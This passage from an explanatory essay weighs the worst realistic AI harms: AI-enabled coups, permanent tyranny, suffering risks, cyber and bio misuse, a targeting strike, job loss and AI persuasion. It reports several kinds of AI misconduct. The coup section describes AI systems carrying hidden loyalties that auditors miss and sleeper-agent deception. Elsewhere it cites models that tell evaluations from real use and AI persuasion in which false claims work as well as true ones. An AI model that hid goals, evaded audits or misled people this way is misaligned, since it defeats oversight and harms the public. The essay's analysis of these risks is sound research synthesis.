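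Two of the findings fit the worry about culture. Users rated these conversations more positively than average, so a company that trained its AI to please people might make the problem worse. Among conversations users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they usually couldn't see what people did afterward.

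None of this measures whether governments or markets are becoming less responsive to people. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link, because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the AI pulls their work away from their own values. That is a plausible early stage of gradual disempowerment. The case for the later stages still rests on argument, and those stages require AI that can replace people in nearly every important role.

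### A coup without soldiers

Dictators have always needed other people to fight, run ministries and keep factories open, and any of them can refuse. Established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check. The report considers future systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. A person who commanded enough of these systems would not have to persuade anyone to join a coup.

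One route is open loyalty. A president, as commander-in-chief, could reasonably ask for military robots that follow presidential orders. Suppose the manufacturer trains them to obey both the president and the law but never settles which comes first. The army might accept them anyway in a crisis if a rival country were deploying its own robots. The flaw would become obvious only when the president gave an illegal order and the robots carried it out.

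A second route is secret loyalty, in which the head of an AI company could tell its AI systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would then build it into the one after that. If AI had already replaced most of the company's engineers, no human employee would need to know. Outside auditors might miss the allegiance if the company's AI were much better at hiding it than their own AI was at finding it.

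A few people could also seize power if they had far better AI than everyone else. They could use it to hack the army's robots, or to design and build their own weapons without employing anyone who might report them. They would not need to match the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening.

Forethought combines these routes in a fictional scenario set in 2030. The US government puts an official named Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The military then deploys large numbers of drones and tanks that run on the later systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Like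 MIRI's story about Sable, this scenario requires outside testers to miss everything important.

The absence of soldiers would matter even more after the coup. An ordinary dictator has to keep generals and officials content because they can change sides, but one with a loyal AI workforce could replace them all, including those who had helped with the coup. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Forethought believes this concentration of power would be unprecedented and could lead to atrocities.

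Unlike the takeover that MIRI fears, this danger would remain even if developers learned to control AI, because reliably obedient robots are useful to a dictator. If developers wrongly believed they had control of their AI, someone might still attempt a coup, and the AI systems might later seize power from the winner.

### Is an AI-enabled coup realistic?

People have seized power for as long as there have been states, so the motive is easy to believe in, but the means don't exist yet. Forethought says every route to seizing power it describes depends on AI far more capable than the systems available when it published its report in April 2025. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run 1 to 10 billion copies, each working about five times as many hours as a person, which is equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers. For this estimate, Forethought assumes that AI will by then use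 computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

Researchers have produced some direct evidence for secret loyalties by training "sleeper agents", AI models that hide a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But Forethought says the deception achieved so far is basic and easy to discover, and takes a lot of technical work to insert. *Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of ways AI could cause lock-in, calls AI-enabled coups a convincing but newly formulated threat with little empirical work behind it.

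The strongest reason to doubt the scenario is that many people would have the motive and opportunity to prevent it. Generals don't want a rival to control their army, and companies don't want a competitor to run the country. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that hidden loyalties in one supplier's robots could not determine the outcome. It also wants AI systems that refuse illegal orders, limits on how many robots one person can command, and off switches that work without the AI's cooperation. It believes these measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts now.

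A powerful leader planning a coup could first remove some of these protections, as Forethought admits. The risk also rises sharply if one AI project gets far ahead of the rest, because nobody else could then check its systems properly. The likelihood of a coup therefore depends a good deal on how governments buy and oversee AI, and much less on the unsolved questions about what goals an AI will develop, which are important to the argument that AI could cause extinction.

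### Could a tyranny last forever?

Whether a tyranny is comparable in severity to extinction depends on how long it would last. Every empire so far has fallen or changed beyond recognition, which is the obvious reason to doubt that any future regime could be permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that this history doesn't rule out permanence, just as a roulette ball's unpredictable motion doesn't stop it from eventually settling in one slot.

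According to the essay, societies have kept changing because rulers die, their children and successors have different values, and the institutions they leave behind stop doing what the rulers intended. Advanced AI might remove each of these causes.

Suppose one power dominated the world and wanted to keep its constitution in force indefinitely. It could train an AI to understand and enforce that constitution, then give it authority over a robot army and police force. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, it could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution meant.

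A ruler might also avoid dying. The essay imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI that closely imitated his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Medical advances might keep a biological ruler alive too. And if most new citizens were AI systems, their makers could design them to approve of the dictatorship, which might then not need secret police.

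Shocks from outside would still be a threat. According to the essay, advanced technology would protect rulers from natural disasters, rebellions and their own mistakes. Once a civilization had discovered nearly everything it could, new inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power. Foreign enemies would not matter if one power ruled the world, or if defense became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. A coup in a single country could therefore become permanent only if it led to one of these two situations.

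Permanence is still a very strong claim. Cappelen and colleagues point out that small yearly risks accumulate when overseeing dangerous AI, and the same applies to dictatorships. A regime with only a 0.1% chance of falling each year would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A regime has a real chance of lasting forever only if its yearly risk of collapse keeps falling toward zero. The essay gives reasons to think that could happen, but they all depend on technology that nobody has built, including AI whose goals stay fixed for millions of years.

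Forethought's essay argues that such events are likely enough to be worth working on, but doesn't claim confidence that they will happen. That position is sensible, and it supports treating permanent tyranny as a real possibility, though not as the usual result of a coup. A shorter tyranny could still be among the worst events in history, even if Bostrom would class it as endurable.

The essay also questions whether extinction is as uniquely permanent as people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, it estimates a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, it estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. And an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilization. Extinction would still be permanent for humans, but anyone who cares mainly about the very long-term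 future has to ask what would replace us, which is just as hard to predict as the effects of a dictatorship.

Gradual disempowerment would probably be easier to reverse than a dictatorship, at least in its early stages, because no ruler would be working to preserve it and almost everyone would gain from undoing it. It would become permanent only if people lost every means of changing course, and by then it would look much like an AI takeover.

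### Suffering on an astronomical scale

Tyranny could also lead to something worse, suffering on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains how such suffering risks, or s-risks, could come about. Not every dystopia is bad enough to count as one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*. An ordinary dictatorship would not qualify, even a permanent one, unless the suffering reached that scale, for example by spreading to other planets.

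Some of the proposed causes involve no wish to hurt anyone. The closest precedent DiGiovanni gives is factory farming. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose to about 70 billion by 2020 because people wanted cheap food and gave little thought to how the animals lived. Future civilizations might treat digital minds the same way. They could put enormous numbers of these minds to work, or run simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated creatures felt pain. If preventing that pain took extra effort, the people or AI systems in charge might not do it.

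This would be an s-risk only if digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute. The risk also depends on how hard it is to build useful minds that don't suffer, and nobody knows that yet. DiGiovanni thinks that if it is very easy, such a catastrophe is unlikely by default.

Deliberate cruelty is rarer but has many precedents. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so the people who most enjoy causing pain may be unusually determined to gain power and unusually good at getting it. Many other people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and a dictator with that belief could punish people on a huge scale. If an AI-enabled coup put such a person in charge permanently, no successor would end the cruelty.

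AI systems might also cause suffering through conflict. For example, two systems with incompatible goals might each control vast resources. One threatens to create millions of suffering minds unless the other, which cares about preventing suffering, gives up some territory. If the threat works, nobody suffers. But the second system may think the first is bluffing, or refuse on principle to avoid inviting more threats. The first may then carry out its threat to show it was serious. Both would end up worse off than if they had made a deal, as countries that go to war often are. DiGiovanni expects AI systems to have strong reasons to avoid this, but notes that people have the same reasons and still fight wars.

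One proposed cause is a "near miss", in which developers almost succeed at alignment. Most misaligned AI systems would be indifferent to suffering, because most possible goals have nothing to do with it. But an AI trained to reduce suffering would have a goal that involves it, so a small error could make the AI try to increase suffering instead. A similar error happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

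For this reason and others, DiGiovanni doubts that work on alignment reliably reduces s-risks. Alignment work would make an indifferent superintelligence less likely, but it might also make near misses more likely and give cruel people better control over AI. It could therefore lower the risk of extinction while raising the risk of something worse. There is no good estimate of how large that effect would be, or even of whether it would outweigh the ways alignment reduces suffering.

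### How likely are the worst futures?

In the guide, DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than risks such as human extinction. There is no direct evidence that they will occur, and most intelligent beings would rather not use their resources to create misery. Several conditions would also have to hold at once. A group or AI system would need to control far more resources than Earth has, and have a reason to cause or tolerate suffering. There would also have to be large numbers of beings capable of suffering, and no one able to stop it.

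The reply is that each part of this has a precedent. People have kept slaves, tortured prisoners, fought pointless wars and built factory farms, and better technology has often allowed them to do such things on a larger scale. These precedents show that s-risks are possible, but not that they are probable. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which exists to work on the problem, also calls them speculative.

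A planner using the reasonable-worst-case standard would leave out s-risks because they depend on several technologies that don't exist. If outcomes are ranked by severity alone, there is a strong case for putting s-risks first. They are harder to rank by expected harm, since an s-risk that is 1,000 times less likely than extinction has to be more than 1,000 times as bad to rank above it. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could easily believe it is that bad, because the victims might outnumber everyone now alive by far more than 1,000 to one.

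But the same reasoning lets almost any imagined horror rank first, as long as it has enough victims. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in exchange for a wallet. If the reward is big enough, handing over the wallet seems the better bet, however unlikely the mugger is to keep the promise. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists this among the open questions about its own field, and says that people may reasonably conclude that s-risks are too unlikely to be a top priority.

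DiGiovanni gives two reasons to work on s-risks besides their expected harm. Very few people study them, so the easiest ways to reduce them may still be available, and preventing the very worst outcomes may be simpler than making AI safe in every respect. Both are reasons to fund research on s-risks even if extinction is the more realistic danger.

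## The case that large-scale misuse and accidents are the worst realistic outcome

An AI takeover, a permanent tyranny and astronomical suffering all depend on technology that nobody has built yet. An emergency planner could reasonably set them aside and concentrate on disasters that might kill thousands or millions of people but leave humanity able to recover. These disasters don't require a superhuman AI with goals of its own. Some groups already want weapons of mass destruction, software already has flaws that attackers can use, and armies already use AI to help choose targets.

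This position resembles the "normal technology" view in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think tank's report on AI and global security. On that view AI is powerful but manageable, as steam and electricity were. The main dangers are careless deployment, people trusting machines too much, and dangerous abilities spreading to more people. The federation uses a standard formula from national security:

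risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Risk here is the product of threat (the people who might cause harm and what they can do), vulnerability (the weakness that lets them succeed), and consequence (the damage that follows). AI could raise all three at once by giving attackers more skill, adding complicated systems that fail in unexpected ways, and leaving less time to respond. If AI increased each by half, the risk would more than triple (1.5³ ≈ 3.4).

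Disasters of this size also have the precedents that the reasonable-worst-case standard requires, such as pandemics and wars. But no AI system has yet contributed to a disaster that large, so even this view goes beyond the evidence from AI.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence backed by more than 30 countries, appeared in February. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of work. These systems can write laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*. A would-be attacker could already find much written information without AI, but a chatbot might also explain why an attempt failed, more as an expert adviser would. That could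 increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

AI companies have taken the possibility seriously. In 2025 several of them released new models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out in testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to a press release for the report carried by AAP. The companies did not show that a novice could succeed with a model's help, so this is weaker evidence than it may sound.

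The report also found that 23% of the best-performing specialized AI tools for biology had potential for misuse, according to Fattahi's (2026) briefing on its findings, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This figure, too, measures what someone might do with a tool. The same software could help a researcher develop a vaccine, so restricting it has a downside.

The main limit on the harm is that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as well as information, to make a weapon. Inside Privacy notes that these barriers leave substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to the real-world risk. Chemical weapons are further limited because a chemical agent doesn't reproduce, so killing more people takes more of it, whereas a contagious disease spreads by itself. A small group that wanted to kill millions would therefore be more likely to do it with a disease, though it would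 have no way to protect its own side once the disease was spreading.

Researchers can't settle the question by counting attacks, because attacks are rare and the first successful one might be the catastrophe. Governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention before they know whether it is necessary. The safety report says that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but that "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable" (quoted in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

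### Cyberattacks and infrastructure

Cybersecurity is different because attacks happen every day and companies keep count. When someone finds a flaw that could let an attacker into a piece of software, it usually gets an entry in a public catalog. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. The website CVE.ICU's count was slightly lower, but more than double its total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

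Part of the increase comes from record-keeping, because two organizations that catalog flaws, one of them VulnCheck, have expanded their work and added old records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains. But AI can also find many flaws itself. In November 2026, Claessens reported in *L'IA d'OpenAI découvre 948 failles dans Linux et développe des stratégies d'exploitation* that AI agents built by OpenAI had found 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, which runs much of the internet. The agents also used flaws to gain the highest level of access. OpenAI prepared fixes and sent several hundred of them to Linux developers for review. Such discoveries make people safer if the flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them.

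So far attackers have used only a small share of the new flaws. By mid-November VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 1,363 of them, or about 1.4% of the year's total, and the share has been steady. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that the number of recorded flaws rose 45% in the first half of the year from the previous six months, while the number that attackers had used rose only 10%. It also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general.

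Google's security analysts see a larger effect. They conclude in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are found and attacked. Their count of flaws under attack is narrower than VulnCheck's but grew faster, according to Greig's news story *Google* (2026). The table shows the figures together.

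| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded (CVE.ICU, in Cornelißen) | 48,150 in all of 2025 | 97,664 by November 14 |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of new flaws (Garrity) | 2.7% in the second half of 2023 | 1.4% in the first half |
| Typical (median) time from publication to known attack (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |
| Exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication (Garrity) | 28.9% in 2025 | 23.4% in the first half |
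| Exploited flaws, Google's count (Greig) | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 by the end of August |

Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at 1.4%, the harm can still grow, because the number of exploited flaws rises with the fast-growing total. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year. If the mid-November figure of 1,363 uses the same method, the monthly number has more than doubled since June. The share for recent flaws may also rise, since attacks often begin months or years after a flaw is published. Garrity says it is too early to know whether attacks will catch up with discoveries, and calls AI's impact so far "real but modest".

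A plausible reason for the shorter delay before an attack is that attackers can learn about a flaw from its fix. They can compare the new version of the software with the old one to see what changed, then attack customers who haven't updated. Greig reports that hackers are getting better at using AI for this. Finding a flaw first therefore helps defenders much less if they take months to install the fix. The US cybersecurity agency now gives federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

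These counts don't measure damage. A flaw used once to deface a blog and a flaw that closed a hospital would each add one to the total. A third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data were in software for running websites. To kill thousands of people, attackers would probably have to break into the systems that run electricity, water or hospitals, and keep them down for longer than backup generators and manual procedures could cover. That would take much longer and be much harder than breaking into a website.

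In February the safety report found that AI could not manage long operations alone. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, AI agents in research tests ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and needed human help to recover from simple errors. The security company Recorded Future (2026) found that AI in real malware mostly handled separate tasks rather than whole operations.

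By November this limit had weakened. Loupia (2026) reported in *Google a repéré des pirates qui laissent l’IA trouver et exploiter* that Google had found a tool on an unprotected server that attackers had used to have AI do the whole job, from finding flaws in websites to attacking them. The attackers were mostly interested in French media and education sites, which are far easier targets than a power grid. Even so, a planner relying on the February finding would have had to revise it within nine months.

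It is also uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. According to a summary quoted on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), the safety report left the question open, while Garrity thinks defenders have the advantage for now. On this evidence, it is easy to imagine an AI-assisted cyberattack that costs billions, but not one that kills as many people as an epidemic.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear war

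War could kill far more people than a cyberattack, though the weapons that attract the most attention may not be the most dangerous. In the early 2020s, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world, far below the threshold of 10% of humanity. They doubted that swarms of autonomous drones would cause such a catastrophe in the near term, because an army would have to produce enormous numbers of them and existing weapons of mass destruction can kill as many people for less money.

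They were more worried about the use of AI in, around or against nuclear weapons. AI could cause a disaster without controlling a launch, by giving the people who make the decision a worse reason to fire or less time to decide. An AI that analyzes radar and satellite data for an early-warning system might mistake something harmless for an incoming missile, and officers with only a few minutes to decide might believe it. Or a country might fire its hidden missiles early in a crisis because it fears that a rival's AI could find them all.

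Maas and colleagues describe several things that could slow this down. Armies are often slow to adopt new technology, early failures make commanders cautious, and governments can agree on limits. They also cite the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that militaries would use AI mostly for logistics and training. That expectation is now out of date, since the United States used AI to help choose targets on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran.

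### Did AI cause the Minab school strike?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation.

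The United States was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that includes AI. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Bloomberg cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan adds that people had relied on the system for work that used to take analysts hours. The article's headline goes further than this evidence, because AI is only one of the four causes and the Pentagon had not published the review. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

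The officials and Palantir could both be right. Software can work exactly as designed and still contribute to a disaster if people trust its output too much or use it to approve targets faster than anyone can check them. If the records were out of date, the software may have processed them correctly and still identified a school as a target.

To decide whether AI caused the deaths, an investigator would have to know what would have happened without it. Analysts working by hand from the same old records might have made the same mistake, or they might have had time to look for newer images, or never have reached the school on their list. The staff cuts make this harder to judge, because a larger team might have caught the error with or without AI.

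Even the companies involved may not know how their products were used. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know how, if at all, Claude had been used in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026).

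US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, responded to the school strike by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Its commanders apparently think AI can catch this kind of mistake as well as contribute to it. More checking by AI could help if it finds old information that people miss, but it could do harm if people then check even less themselves.

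The answer to this question affects how dangerous AI appears. The strike killed about three times as many people as California's SB 53 requires for a "catastrophic risk", yet it probably doesn't fit any of the three kinds of incident that the law covers. Forecasters who estimate the chance of a major AI harm event also need a rule for cases like this. Counting only deaths caused by AI malfunctions will make the toll look small, while counting every disaster in which someone relied on AI will make it grow as armies and hospitals adopt the technology, even if they make fewer mistakes overall.

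### Does this view stop at the familiar?

People who worry most about extinction can accept all of this evidence and still object that it leads planners to the wrong conclusion. Disasters with precedents are easier to study, but they aren't necessarily the most important. A far larger disaster could deserve more attention even if it were much less likely, because its expected harm could still be greater.

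The cybersecurity evidence supports part of this objection. If AI can overcome an apparent limit between February and November, a plan based on what it has already done may be too narrow by the time anyone carries it out. Waiting for precedents works especially poorly for disasters that allow no second attempt, which is how MIRI describes a takeover. The most severe disasters in this category are also not very familiar, since nobody has fought a nuclear war in which both sides had the bomb or started a pandemic with an engineered virus.

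The usual reply is that planners don't have to choose, because many of the same safeguards work against both kinds of disaster. In one report, the Federation of American Scientists recommends layers of defense meant to be useful whether AI proves to be a normal technology or something that people struggle to control. Companies and governments would test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report accidents. High-risk uses, including military ones, would need independent review and records of what the AI did. Better cyber defenses and public health plans would limit the damage when prevention failed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the report, so it is unsurprising that the recommendations cover those risks too.

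There is good reason to expect some overlap, because a misaligned AI would have to act in the physical world and might use the same methods as a human attacker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and causes a pandemic. Strong security around AI models would have made the theft harder, and fast vaccines would have made the pandemic less deadly, even if planners had adopted both measures only to stop terrorists.

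The overlap is incomplete, though. Safeguards against misuse mostly try to keep dangerous people away from powerful AI, which does nothing about an AI whose own goals are the problem. Tests also have the weakness MIRI pointed out, and Fattahi reports the safety report's finding that models are learning to tell evaluations from real use. A superintelligence might also find an attack that no human defender had considered. Someone who expects superintelligence soon would therefore want measures that aren't on this list, such as alignment research or MIRI's proposed off switch.

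Some safeguards could make another danger worse. The federation recommends delaying or restricting access to capabilities that would help attackers more than defenders. This is a sensible precaution against terrorism, but it would leave the most powerful AI with a few companies and governments, and Forethought describes exclusive access as one route to a coup. A government that restricts access would therefore also have to let independent outsiders inspect how the people with access use the AI.

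## The case that economic disruption and the erosion of trust matter most

Some critics of restricting access to powerful AI think it is a mistake to plan around catastrophes. They think the worst realistic harms from AI are social. People could lose their livelihoods while a few owners grow richer, and citizens could stop agreeing on basic facts. These harms are less severe than extinction, but the critics argue that they should come first because they are more likely and earlier technologies have caused similar ones.

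The view that AI is a powerful but manageable "normal technology" is named after *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The harms they consider likely include job losses in particular occupations, inequality, discrimination, mass surveillance, a weaker free press and the loss of social trust. If AI is a normal technology, they write, these risks "become far more important than the catastrophic ones". This ranking depends on their forecast of how AI will develop, so someone who expects superintelligence within a few years has no reason to accept it.

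### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a new AI method, developing useful products, and reorganizing work around those products. The last step usually takes longest. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings, production lines and hiring. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains still barely showed in productivity statistics.

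Safety concerns slow adoption further. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be cautious.

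The argument makes it harder to rank unemployment first. If AI spreads over decades, so will most of the job losses, and workers will have time to move into other jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of those jobs to consist of supervising AI. But slow change can still do great harm, and they point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought exploitation, harsh working conditions and inequality as people crowded into cities. They worry most about how companies and governments will use AI for their own ends, which could do harm without a sudden wave of layoffs.

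The forecast of slow adoption is weakest where competition is intense. The US military's use of AI targeting in Iran is an important exception, though it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who explicitly exclude military AI from their essay. Criminals don't need institutional approval to adopt AI either. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of organizational change, and they rely instead on better defenses.

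The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast more broadly, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits. The main question is whether people will remain the bottleneck. An old company may need ten years to retrain its managers, but a new one that runs mostly on AI might have few to retrain. If such companies can take customers from the old ones, the history of electric factories is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

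After their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean predictable or trivial. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and say that adapting to it will take "dramatic institutional change". They also want evidence on whether AI could speed up its own improvement. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change, so their remaining disagreement with people who expect an upheaval is largely about speed.

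### Why they distrust extinction forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. The risk from the asteroid YR4 was speculative in the same sense. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and the 2% reflected gaps in their measurements, which further observations filled. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast misalignment with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about what people will decide to do, and more research is unlikely to remove it.

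They also object to the probabilities assigned to an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record and no precise model, so they have to use personal judgment, and their answers often differ by factors of ten or more.

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group that investigates the effects of automated systems, took a similar position in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously but reject the way many people calculate them. Multiplying a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people produces a result that outweighs any harm to people living today. They call this calculation falsely precise. It also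 leaves out rights, since on many moral views a government may not violate one person's dignity to bring a larger benefit to others. They also accuse some AI leaders of treating superintelligence as inevitable, when societies could decide whether to build it.

The objection to nearly infinite numbers is strong, but the case for worrying about extinction doesn't need them, since even a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A lack of good data also doesn't make a risk small. It may only mean that the estimate could be far too high or far too low. The asteroid supports this reading, because the astronomers responded to their 2% estimate by looking harder. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty, but they oppose restricting people's freedom based on the current estimates.

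### How many jobs AI has taken so far

In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. By December 2026, a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The speed of adoption therefore varies widely by industry, as the normal-technology view predicts, though some industries are already well advanced.

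The damage to employment is hard to see in national figures, which combine the effects of AI with those of everything else in the economy. US unemployment was a low 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

To isolate AI's effect on jobs, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reports. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. Goldman also thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, but it estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. That gain is larger than the counted losses, but it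 does little for a graphic designer who isn't trained in construction work.

The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. But the count leaves out companies that stop hiring junior staff because AI does their work. If many companies are doing this, hiring would be weak. The November figures do show weak hiring, though it has many other possible causes.

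In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, he agreed with them about jobs, partly because employment and wages were still rising even in occupations that seemed easy to automate. Hiring has since weakened, but the evidence still fits a slow change better than a collapse.

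Concentrated wealth is a separate problem from unemployment, and employment figures are a poor measure of it. AI could leave the unemployment rate at 4% while moving a growing share of income from workers to shareholders. To detect that, economists would have to track wages, profits and the ownership of AI companies over several years.

### How persuasive is AI?

The evidence on persuasion is more direct, because researchers can run experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinion, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that tried to raise the rating, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic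 unrelated to politics.

The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second round, the researchers let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
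|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

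AI also increased how much people gave to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence relative to the control group, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The results on accuracy are the most troubling for anyone worried about shared facts. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could also barely tell when they were being misled. How strongly they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

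Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had become too small to detect.

People had also been paid to have these conversations. In ordinary life a chatbot would need an opportunity to bring up politics, and its user would have to keep reading. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion under more natural conditions. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get comfortable with it.

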